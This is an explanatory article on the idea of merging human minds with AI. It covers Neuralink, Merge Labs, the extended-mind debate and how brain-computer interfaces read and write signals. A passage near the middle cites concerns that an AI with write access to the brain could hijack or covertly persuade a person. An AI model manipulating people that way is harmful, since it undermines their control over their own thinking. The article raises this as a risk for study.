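# Merging human minds with AI: meaning, feasibility, desirability and why it is treated as speculative

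## The idea of merging with AI and where it came from

Merging with AI is a long-term scenario, which nobody has yet realized, in which people join their minds to AI systems instead of using them as separate tools. A device in or around the brain would carry signals in both directions, fast enough for the AI system to do part of the person's thinking. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), the blogger Tim Urban imagined the daily life of a woman with such a device. Her front door unlocks when she intends to go in, and the coffee machine starts when she wants coffee. On a hike, she sends what she sees and hears straight into her husband's senses. When she needs a fact at work, she just knows it, and she can't tell whether it came from her memory or from a computer elsewhere. When her AI system solves a problem she has been working on, the solution feels like her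 own idea.

Advocates have called the scenario "the merge" since 2017. A more exact term is deep integration, a lasting two-way coupling in which an AI system does part of a person's thinking and the person cannot easily do without it.

### The basic concepts

Neurons are cells that signal one another by firing spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. What a person sees, intends or remembers depends on which of the brain's billions of neurons fire, and when.

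A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer, alters brain activity on a computer's instructions, or does both. Engineers call the recording "reading" and the altering "writing". An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor reads brain activity. A cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve, is an early example of writing. Both devices make up for a lost or missing ability. Enhancement instead raises a healthy person's abilities above their normal level, and merging with AI would be an extreme form of it.

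Engineers measure information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a choice among N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Picking one symbol out of 32 therefore conveys 5 bits. Bandwidth is the usable information a channel carries per second. Someone who picks two such symbols every second sends 10 bits per second.

The remaining terms come from AI research and philosophy. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Uploading means moving a mind from its brain to a computer. One proposed route is to scan the brain and run an emulation of it. Another is gradual replacement, in which surgeons or machines replace parts of the brain one at a time with artificial ones that do the same job. Unlike uploading,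 merging with an AI system could leave a person's biological brain whole.

### From symbiosis to "the merge"

The idea is much older than the devices. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" before many years had passed. He compared the partnership he wanted between these two very different thinkers to that of the fig tree and a certain insect, which depend on each other for reproduction and food respectively. His reason was practical. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. Licklider acknowledged that observing only himself was weak evidence, but he used it to decide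 that machines should do the routine work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

Licklider's symbiosis differs from the later idea of a merge in two ways. His prerequisites were time-sharing (letting many users work on one computer), memory, programming languages, and input and output equipment, and none of these touches the brain itself. He also expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. Later advocates instead treat the prospect of machines pulling ahead as a reason to merge, so that humans are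 not left behind.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide readership and put a date on it. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach the human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. The singularity is the point at which machines improve so quickly that nobody can usefully predict what comes next. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. Kurzweil has since become an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up that hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a headset. According to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, the headset shown when the company announced his role was a non-working mock-up.

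Elon Musk made merging with AI the purpose of a company, Neuralink. News of the firm broke in late March 2017, and Urban published his account of it on 20 April. The critical blog The Question Concerning Technology (2017) pointed out that Urban had written with Musk's approval and the cooperation of Neuralink's researchers. His account is therefore a good guide to Musk's aims, but a much weaker guide to whether they were achievable.

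Musk told Urban that AI would far surpass human intelligence. People could fall behind and live, at best, like house cats, or they could merge with AI through what he called a digital "tertiary layer" of the brain. He thought the outcome would depend on bandwidth. Someone typing on a phone with two thumbs sends information so slowly that, in his view, a fast AI system would simply act independently of people. Neuralink's team spoke of recording a million neurons at once, when the best implants could measure about 500.

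Musk also said that people without disabilities might be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked in patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* said this would not happen. The period Musk gave, 2025 to 2027, has not quite ended, but the devices are still experimental. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* reported in October 2026 that only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BCI in clinical trials. At least 21 of them were Neuralink volunteers.

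Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, did much to popularize the word "merge". His December 2017 essay "The Merge" began by describing the idea as a popular topic in Silicon Valley (Foundation for American Innovation, *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, 2026). Altman used the term more loosely than Musk did, so that either electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot would count. In this loose sense, he said, the merge had already started. The blogger Alex Hudson (2017) wrote the same day that he was fairly sure it had not, and pointed out that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people along.

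Altman, like Musk, was motivated by fear of what would happen without a merge. In a passage quoted by The Nation (2026), he wrote that without a successful merge, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman still held the idea in June 2025, when he wrote in a blog post covered by TechRadar that "the merge happens slowly".

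### Merge Labs

The word "merge" became part of a company's name with Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that the company announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. Seed funding is the first large sum that a start-up takes from investors, and it is usually far smaller. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* ranked the company as the second most heavily funded brain-computer interface effort in the United States, after Neuralink.

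Three of the six founders are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who develops ways of imaging and controlling cells deep inside the body. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman had earlier co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that built ultrasound devices for the brain. The other three, Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, are entrepreneurs who knew one another through World, a project to verify people's identities. Blania told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that he had come to regard such a device as at least as important as human-level AI itself, because it would make AI meaningful to people.

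OpenAI took part in the funding, alongside Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* noted that the size of OpenAI's stake was unknown. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, repeated a report by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI had invested the most. OpenAI's announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), described Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". But Altman also runs OpenAI, and Bowden called the investment circular.

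Merge Labs says its mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI gave a more practical reason for investing. Its managers expect BCIs to become a natural way for anyone to use AI, and expect AI software to work out what a user intends from weak, noisy brain signals. The two companies plan to collaborate on AI models for scientific research.

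The technical plan is meant to avoid the drawbacks of electrodes. An electrode picks up the clearest signal right beside the neurons, but pushing it deeper risks more damage, and scar tissue can weaken the signal over time. An implant also usually covers only one area of the brain, such as the part that controls movement. In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Merge Labs staff wrote that they meant to "avoid implants into brain tissue" and to connect with neurons through molecules.

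They want to use ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, another company in the field, explains the principle. When neurons fire, more blood flows to them. Ultrasound waves scatter off the red blood cells, and a computer turns the echoes into a map of blood flow, which it can use to infer which regions are active. Because blood flow reflects neural firing only indirectly and slowly, Merge Labs hopes to add proteins to the neurons themselves. These "molecular reporters" would interact with the sound waves and reveal more precisely what each cell is doing. Norman said that ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and still resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. Shapiro added that it might also change brain activity, which would let the device write as well as read.

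Most of the results behind this plan predate the company. Shapiro's laboratory has published many papers on sensing and controlling cells with ultrasound. Forest Neurotech tested its technology on patients, and Infobae reported that the team, working with medical centres in Los Angeles, detected brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. These findings are real, but following a person's thoughts would require far more than detecting a response to sound. The skull is also an obstacle, and Aleph's engineers say that the best ultrasound results of recent years came from brains with the skull removed. In June 2026 they published what they believe is the most detailed image of blood vessels in a living human brain yet taken through an intact skull. The image shows anatomy, which does not by itself reveal what the neurons are doing.

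Merge Labs itself has shown much less. BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, a weak source because it is an entry in an unsigned device database, lists the project as pre-clinical, with no published human data. The founders would not tell Core Memory how the proteins would get into the brain. The likely method is gene therapy, in which a carrier delivers genetic instructions to cells so that they make the protein. No current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a dose large enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania said there was "a lot of scientific risk" and thought the work would probably take many years.

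The company had also not said by October 2026 which medical or commercial uses it would offer, although its founders intend to begin with trials on patients. By then Will Biederman, who founded Forest Neurotech with Norman and Aflalo, had launched a rival with a narrower aim, Bridge Neurotech, with $13.5 million to build a wearable ultrasound reader. Constantin (2026) reported in *The pieces are finally in place* that Bridge's first human study was enrolling healthy adults and people with certain artificial implants replacing part of the skull.

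Norman holds that restoring functions and adding new ones lie on a continuum, so the devices that help patients today will eventually serve anyone who wants more. Whether that continuum extends to merging with AI depends partly on what merging means, since Altman's chatbot friend and Musk's extra layer of the brain are very different. It also depends on whether engineers can build the link and whether a brain could use it. Whether people should want a merge that worked is a separate question, which involves whether it would keep them in control of advanced AI, whether a merged person would still be the same person, and how merging would affect everyone else.

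## What counts as deep integration of a mind with an AI

The philosopher Robert Long narrowed the meaning of "merge" by distinguishing merging from two other uses that brain-computer interfaces might have in a world with advanced AI. The first is enhancement, which might bring a new sense or a better memory. The second is aiding alignment, which would use recordings of brain activity to teach AI systems what people think and value. The pseudonymous blogger niplav adopts this division in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. Long noted that an alignment aid would only need to read the brain, whereas enhancement and merging would also need to write to it.

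He did not explain how a merge would work, and merging is hard to distinguish from enhancement. An implant that stored phone numbers would improve someone's memory with no AI involved. If a program in the implant also chose which number to bring to mind, it would do a little of the person's thinking.

### Five features of a coupling

How deeply a person is integrated with an AI system depends on at least five things: how fast and in which direction information flows between them, what the person loses when the link breaks, whether the person's judgment or the system's output prevails when the two conflict, whether the person experiences the system's output as their own thought, and whether the person can undo the integration.

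Speed matters because people tend to hand over a piece of thinking when a machine does it faster. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's measurements of people playing Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees took about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 with a button, including 200 to select the button. Players used the button both to place shapes and to check whether they would fit, which they would otherwise have done in their heads.

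The direction in which information flows also matters. A phone receives information from a person and sends information back, but everything it sends passes through the eyes or ears, and the person can notice a message before deciding whether to believe it. A device that wrote information to the brain might not give the person that chance.

Loss on disconnection is easiest to see in a patient. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) describes a man who uses a speech implant to communicate and work at home without researchers present. ALS, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. According to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*, the man, Casey Harrell, averages 56 words a minute with the implant. An earlier study found that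 he typed about 6.3 words a minute using head movements. If the implant failed, he would still have all his thoughts but would express them much more slowly.

Urban's account of the "tertiary layer", which niplav quotes at length, describes an AI that people would experience as part of themselves. Musk told Urban, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban compared the layer to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and drives. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and the woman in Urban's story likewise takes her AI system's solution for her own idea. If the person and the system disagreed about a plan, the dispute would feel like an argument with oneself. Urban admitted that he struggled with this idea and for a long time could only picture a voice in his head, which would still be somebody else's.

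Not everyone would welcome the change. Clark and Chalmers quote a 1992 science-fiction novel by Maureen McHugh, whose narrator, Zhang, can suddenly get information from a computer system without plugging in. He used to know which thoughts were his and which came from the system, but now he can't tell "what is system and what is Zhang".

Undoing a coupling can mean removing the device or restoring the abilities the person had before it, and the first may be possible without the second. In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries and looks things up when he needs them. Anyone could take the notebook away, but this would not bring back his memory.

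Five cases, two of which nobody has built, compare as follows.

| Case | Rate and direction | Loss on disconnection | Who prevails in a disagreement | Experienced as own thought? | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone user | Both ways, through eyes, ears and fingers | Stored facts, directions, contacts | The person, but often only among the options on the screen | Usually not | Yes, at once |
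| Otto and his notebook | Both ways, by reading and handwriting; slow | Most of what he has recently learned | The notebook, since he has no memory to set against it | He relies on it without a second thought, but he can see that he is reading | He can give up the notebook but can't recover his memory |
| Speech-implant user whose sentences a language model completes | From brain to computer; back only by screen and loudspeaker | Most of the speed of communication | The brain signal when it is clear, the language model in close calls | The message is the user's own; a predicted word may not be | Yes, by switching it off; removing the electrodes takes surgery |
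| Musk's "tertiary layer" (not built) | Both ways, directly with the brain, very fast | Whatever thinking the person had left to it | Not specified | Yes, this is the aim | Unknown |
| Half-replaced brain (not built) | Both ways, as fast as the tissue it replaced | Half of the brain's work | Nobody, if the new parts only do the old tissue's job | Presumably, though philosophers dispute it | No, the tissue is gone |

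A case can be strong on one feature and weak on another. Otto depends heavily on the slowest channel of the five, while a phone user has a much faster channel but could manage without it for a week. The half-replaced brain is the most closely coupled case, but it may contain no AI system in the usual sense. Parts that copy the behaviour of neurons would keep a mind working as before without adding a new source of thought. Deep integration therefore requires both close coupling and an AI system that contributes thinking of its own. A speech implant meets neither condition fully, because it does not write to the brain and its language model helps with wording but not with what to say.

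### How much of the sentence comes from the user

Even help with wording raises the question of whose sentence it is. Most speech implants work in two steps (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025, *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*). A decoder first turns brain activity into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language. An n-gram language model then assembles the phonemes into likely sentences, using statistics on how often short runs of words occur. Some typing implants have a similar last step. The device described in Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* decodes attempted finger movements into letters, which then pass through a predictive language model.

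Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) reported on a preprint, posted in August 2026, in which Gorenshtein and nine colleagues tried to measure the two shares. They studied P300 spellers, which need no surgery, rather than speech implants. The user wears a cap of sensors and looks at a grid of letters whose rows and columns flash in turn. About 300 milliseconds after the intended letter flashes, the brain produces a characteristic electrical response, the P300, and the computer works out which row and column caused it.

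The researchers went back to recordings of 3,373 selections by 47 people with ALS. They decoded each one again in combination with 25 different language models, from simple 5-grams, which predict the next item from the four before it, to a model with 46.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The usual way to combine the two kinds of evidence is Bayes' rule:

P(letter | brain signal, earlier text) ∝ P(brain signal | letter) × P(letter | earlier text)

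The first factor on the right is the evidence from the brain. The second, the language prior, is the probability the language model assigns before it gets any brain signal. Suppose a user has spelled "wa", and the brain signal favours "r" over "t" by two to one. If the language model favours "t" over "r" by six to one, the product favours "t" by three to one. The system then picks "t", which corrects a poor signal if the user wanted "water" but introduces an error if the user wanted "warm".

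On average, the brain signal accounted for 91.4 per cent of the shift in the system's probabilities (95 per cent confidence interval 89.6 to 93.4), and the language prior for the other 8.6 per cent. The median for the prior was only 2.9 per cent, so a minority of cases that relied heavily on it must have raised the average. In 4.4 per cent of selections, the combined system chose the correct letter where the brain signal alone would have missed it. The results hardly changed across 21 neural-network models.

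On these spellers the user supplied more than nine-tenths of the evidence, which suggests something closer to the opposite of the "illusion of neural control" that Yesil Science said the study exposed. Yesil Science's worry about unusual words is better supported. A strong language model could override someone who is spelling a rare name, and the 4.4 per cent counts only the cases in which the prior helped.

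The result may not carry over to speech implants, which have to recover whole sentences from a stream of uncertain sounds. The study was also retrospective, so the participants never saw these 25 models' predictions and could not change what they spelled in response.

People respond to convenient suggestions. Engineers at Rutgers University built a P300 speller, ChatBCI-Assist, that offers complete phrases next to the letters. Spelling "I want water" one letter at a time can take more than a dozen selections, while choosing it as a phrase takes one, according to Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words*. In tests on ten healthy people, described in Chip.pl's *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (2026), users produced 19.7 characters a minute when they had to copy sentences exactly and 30.7 when only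 the meaning had to match. Chip.pl rightly warned against interpreting this as faster reading of the brain, since the AI system may prepare most of the message. Choosing from a given number of equally likely options conveys the same number of bits whether the options are letters or sentences.

The language model wrote most of the characters in such a message, but the person made all the decisions and could reject every suggestion and spell the words out. Whoever contributes most of the text need not have the final say, as when a minister signs a letter that an assistant drafted. The danger is that the person starts approving messages without reading them.

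### Whether a device can be part of a mind

The standard argument that something outside the head can literally belong to a person's mind is Clark and Chalmers's. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides it into two parts, one about mental processes and one about beliefs. The first part compares three people who must judge whether shapes on a screen would fit into sockets. One can only rotate the shapes in imagination. Another can also press a button that rotates them on the screen. The last, in some "cyberpunk future", has a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does. The argument then runs:

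1. Rotating a shape with the implant would be a cognitive process, just as rotating it in imagination is.
2. The button and the implant do the same computation, and differ only in that one of them works outside the head.
3. Being outside the head can't disqualify a process by itself, because the dispute is about whether the mind stops at the skull.
4. So rotating the shape with the button is part of the person's cognitive process as well.

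Philosophers call the general rule behind this the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it does a job that people would not hesitate to call cognitive if it happened in the head.

The second part is about Otto, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. He looks in his notebook, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga also hears about the exhibition, but she remembers where the museum is and walks there without looking it up.

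5. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
6. The entry in Otto's notebook is just as ready, and guides him in the same way.
7. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays, wherever it is.
8. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief is outside his head.

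Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there. In their view, the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

Clark and Chalmers hold that the coupling between a person and a tool must be reliable but need not be permanent. To the objection that a notebook, unlike a brain, can get lost, they answer that brains also lose abilities for a while in sleep or drunkenness. They think people may one day plug modules into their brains, such as one for extra short-term memory, and that a module's work would be "just as cognitive" as if it had always been there.

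The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised a more damaging objection. As You On AI Field Guide's *Andy Clark* sums it up, something can be causally coupled to cognition without being part of it. A mathematician's thinking and the movements of her pencil constantly affect each other, but nobody concludes that the pencil does mathematics. Adams and Aizawa also argued that real thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook have only the meaning that readers give them.

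Clark answered that a single neuron does not do mathematics either. A part of a thinking system need not itself think, and in his view coupling matters because it brings the notebook into a system where it can play the role of a memory. This answers the pencil objection but does not settle the dispute, because Adams and Aizawa reject premise 7. They think that a state needs the right kind of meaning to be a belief, and that playing the right role is not enough. Other critics take a middle position called embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes it as the view that thinking depends heavily on the environment without the environment literally becoming part of the mind.

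The argument also applies more easily to a notebook than to an AI system. Applying parity means imagining the same process happening in a head, which is hard when no head could do it, as when a language model condenses a thousand papers in a minute. *From computers to cultivation* sets out an alternative, the complementarity principle, on which an outside resource can belong to a cognitive system because it does what the brain does not. This suits AI better, but it gives up the comparison with Inga that made Otto's case persuasive. Otto also wrote his own notebook, whereas an AI system's answers come from data and training that the user did not choose, so they resemble another person's advice more than a memory.

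The argument also doesn't support Musk's claim that the layer would feel like oneself. Clark and Chalmers say that external things can be part of a belief, but they allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone. A device could be part of someone's mind in their sense and still feel foreign. A suggestion could also feel like one's own idea even though it came entirely from a company's server.

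### AI as part of the self

Clark (2025) has since applied the idea to AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* argues that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other resources, and that seeing this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. If he is right, merging with AI would continue something that began with writing. But "merging" would then also describe nearly everyone who has used a pen, which would make the word less informative.

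In *Position*, a paper published in May 2026, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou distinguish three ways of seeing AI: as a tool, as a social agent that people deal with much as they deal with one another, and as part of the self. They favour the third, and conclude that safety has to come from what they call co-regulation, in which the person and the AI system each constrain the other, rather than from controlling an external system. People would still set goals and make value judgments, and AI systems would look for patterns and explore alternatives.

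Gutoreva and colleagues' most useful point is about source monitoring, the mental processes by which people keep track of where information came from. Someone who remembers that a claim came from an advertisement can discount it. They fear that people who rely on fluent AI answers will lose this habit, and they want AI systems to show their sources and admit uncertainty. The goal Musk describes for his tertiary layer is close to the failure they describe, because the layer would succeed to the extent that people stopped noticing which ideas came from the AI system.

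They also question the assumption that a phone user stays in control. Following other researchers, they describe a "System 0", in which AI filters information before a person starts to think about it. The person can then reject only the items that the AI lets through. They acknowledge that System 0 has no direct empirical support yet.

One proposed measure of coupling is mutual information, the number of bits that one party's decisions reveal about the other's. If a person and an AI system each answer "yes" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit when they always agree and 0 when their answers are unrelated. But mutual information can be high even when neither party influences the other. Two doctors who have never met, for example, may agree because they are looking at the same X-ray. A comparison with people who worked without the AI system would help separate influence from shared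 evidence.

According to the paper, nobody has directly validated its framework. Most of its everyday examples, such as listeners who accept a music service's yearly summary as knowledge about themselves, show that software influences people. Adams and Aizawa could accept this and still deny that the software is part of anyone's mind. Their objection doesn't undermine the case for studying the person and the AI system together, because the two can need joint supervision without being one mind.

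In Clark's own version of the extended mind, the organism, and the brain within it, remains the core and currently the most active part of any extended system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this by describing "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine does the central work and people are among the resources it draws on. Clark's word "currently" leaves room for that possibility. In a coupling with a much more capable AI system, the human might have the supporting role that a notebook has in Clark's account.

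### Whether merging is more than faster interaction

niplav could find no public explanation of what merging with an AI system would mean, and thought it worrying that a whole company had grown out of the idea. Most proposals, in niplav's view, come down to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can probably do everything on a computer that a BCI user could, only more slowly. And if a BCI made people twice as fast at supervising an AI system, the gain would vanish once the system became twice as fast too. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, but the objection needs little of either.

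It works well against Altman's chatbot friend and against today's implants, which mostly replace a lost keyboard or voice. Speed still matters somewhat. Tetris players used the button for part of their thinking because it rotated pieces faster than they could in their heads, and a faster link to an AI system would lead people to hand over many more tasks for the same reason. But a fast enough phone would do this too. Dependence and permanence don't distinguish merging either, since Otto depends on a paper notebook, and a phone would still be a phone if nobody could put it down.

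Writing to the brain differs in kind from anything a keyboard can do. niplav's essay warns that an AI system with write access could hijack a person more easily than one limited to text, since people have long experience of resisting manipulation in words and none of resisting it in their neurons. The experience of owning one's thoughts would also differ in kind. The person Urban imagined would not know whether an idea came from them or the AI, while colleagues can tell who suggested what, however fast they work together.

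Advocates of merging have been least specific about whether the person or the AI would have the final say. niplav describes several possible meanings of merging, each with a different answer. The AI system might propose outcomes and carry out whichever ones the person rated highest. The person might do the long-term planning while the system handled the short-term steps. Or the system might act by itself, with the person able to override its decisions. The same implant could support all of these arrangements, though they would lead to very different lives.

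Urban's comparison with the limbic system does not distinguish between them. niplav objects that an advanced AI system might be a cleverer mind than the cortex, with goals of its own, whereas the limbic system is not. Hunger can lead someone to break a diet, but it can't present better arguments than theirs. An AI system might do so every time, and if its reasons also felt like the person's own, the person couldn't tell that it had persuaded them.

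## How brains and machines exchange signals, and how far that has got

The "tertiary layer" that Musk describes would need a device that carries detailed information both out of the brain and into it. The best implants now carry about ten bits per second out of the brain. Devices that send signals into the brain can calm a tremor or show a blind person the outline of a letter, but none can deliver a fact or an idea.

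### From a spike to a sentence

A firing neuron briefly changes the voltage in the fluid around it. An electrode, a small metal contact, can pick up this change of less than a thousandth of a volt from about a tenth of a millimetre away. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a chip measures it tens of thousands of times a second. Software then finds the sharp dips that mark each firing and counts them in windows of perhaps 20 milliseconds.

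A program called a decoder turns the counts into an estimate of what the person is trying to do. A simple decoder for a computer cursor calculates

v = Wx + b

where x is the list of spike counts from all the electrodes in the latest window, v is the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed, and W and b are numbers that the software has to learn. To train it, researchers ask the person to try to follow a moving dot. They know where the dot went, so the software can choose the values of W and b that would have kept the cursor closest to it. If the count at one electrode rises whenever the person tries to move right, that electrode gets a positive weight for rightward speed. Many newer decoders replace the equation with a neural network, but they learn from the same kind of example.

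The person adapts as well. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French account based on the company's own publications, Neuralink's participants begin by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

Speech implants work by recording the brain's commands to muscles that no longer respond properly. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old woman in Michigan with primary lateral sclerosis, a rare disease of the nerve cells that control movement. She is the first participant in a trial of an implant with more than 400 electrodes, made by the company Paradromics. When she tries to make a "p" sound, the activity for "p" appears in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, even though her mouth can't produce the sound clearly. A wire under the skin carries the signals from her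 head to a transmitter in her chest, which sends them to a receiver connected to a computer. A decoder and a language model then turn the signals into sentences, as described earlier.

Decoding works because patterns of brain activity repeat. Vikash Gilja, the chief scientific officer of Paradromics, told News India Times that the activity is consistent for the same word and distinct for different words. Over weeks and months, however, electrodes can shift and scar tissue can form around them, so the decoder may need retraining.

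### Why writing is harder than reading

To send signals into the brain, a computer selects electrodes and sets the strength and timing of the current. A stimulator sends a short pulse through each electrode and then an equal pulse in the opposite direction, because leftover charge can corrode the metal and harm the tissue. The current makes some nearby neurons fire, and their spikes travel through the brain's own connections.

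Established treatments of this kind exchange very little information with the brain. Deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses through electrodes far below the brain's surface, has reduced the tremors of Parkinson's disease for decades. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on the website of MIT's college of computing, describes a newer, adaptive version that detects signs of the disease in the patient's brain activity and adjusts the pulses in response. This version both reads and writes signals, but the information exchanged amounts to little more than whether the stimulation should be stronger or weaker.

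The German company CorTec has combined the two directions differently. Its implant stimulated one stroke patient's brain to help movement recover and also let the patient control a computer. The company's chief executive says in Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that, to the company's knowledge, no single implant had done both before. The stimulation was a therapy, though, and did not convey information to the patient.

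Writing precise content into the brain is a much harder problem. A device that reads brain activity can work from a small sample. A vast number of neurons take part in an attempt to say a word, but a few hundred electrodes can identify the word, much as a pollster can predict an election by asking a few thousand voters. Changing the election result would require reaching far more people. Similarly, a device that writes a thought might have to produce the right activity in a large share of the neurons involved, while the others continued their existing activity.

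Electric current also activates neurons imprecisely. It spreads through the tissue and sets off whichever cells and passing nerve fibres respond most easily, whatever they represent. These neurons fire almost together, whereas a natural pattern depends on particular neurons firing at particular times.

Even if engineers could control every neuron perfectly, they would need to know which activity to produce. When they train a speech decoder, they know which sentence the person is trying to say, but nobody has a comparable record of the activity that would make someone know that a museum is on 53rd Street. The right pattern would presumably depend on what else the person remembers about museums and New York, so a pattern copied from one brain might mean nothing in another. Mistakes would also be harder to catch than a wrong word on a screen.

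The senses are an exception because they are laid out in order. Neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field, and positions along the inner ear correspond to pitches. Engineers can therefore send a simple picture as a pattern of dots without understanding how the brain recognizes a face, but they have no such map for memories or arguments.

### Six ways to reach the neurons

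Engineers can get a clearer signal by placing devices closer to its source, but doing so may cause more harm. The main options compare roughly as follows.

| Method | What it picks up | Coverage | Main risks | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | Spikes from single neurons or small groups | A few square millimetres per array | Brain surgery, bleeding, infection, scarring | Nearly two years of home use in one man; threads came loose within weeks in another |
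| Surface grids | Combined activity of many neurons | Up to many square centimetres | Surgery through the skull, but nothing enters the brain tissue | US clearance for one grid covers less than 30 days |
| Devices in blood vessels | Combined activity, through the vessel wall | Areas beside large veins | Clots or damage to the vessel | First version used by ten people; trials of the second on hold |
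| Ultrasound | Mostly blood flow, in details of about 0.1 mm | Potentially almost the whole brain | Low from outside the head; surgery if the device must sit under the skull | Unknown for daily use |
| Biohybrid implants | Activity of added living neurons | Wherever those neurons make connections | Rejection or unwanted growth | Unknown in people |
| Scalp electrodes | Blurred activity of very large groups of neurons | Much of the brain's surface | Very low | The user can replace the cap |

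Penetrating electrodes give the sharpest signal from the smallest area. According to the 2025 review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, the speech implant used by Casey Harrell, the man with ALS, has four square arrays, each 3.2 millimetres across, with electrodes that go 1.5 millimetres deep. Its 256 electrodes cover less than half a square centimetre of the brain.

Neuralink uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the brain. In 2024, several threads slipped out of the brain of its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, weeks after surgery. He lost control of the computer cursor until the company changed the software that interprets the signals, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after it made corrections.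 The company also says it has recorded no serious adverse effects linked to the device. No independent group appears to have checked either claim.

Precision Neuroscience makes a surface grid that is thinner than a human hair and lies on top of the brain without piercing it. Synchron's device, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube like the ones that hold arteries open. Surgeons insert it through the jugular vein in the neck and guide it to a vein over the motor cortex, so they don't need to open the skull. Ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version and used it to send messages, shop online and control an iPad.

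Synchron's second version is fully wireless and has fewer electrodes. The company paused its trials in 2026 after finding a fault in the cable that links the implant to the electronics elsewhere in the body. Synchron said the decision was its own and it had found no safety problem. The fault had little to do with neuroscience, but it would still disconnect a user.

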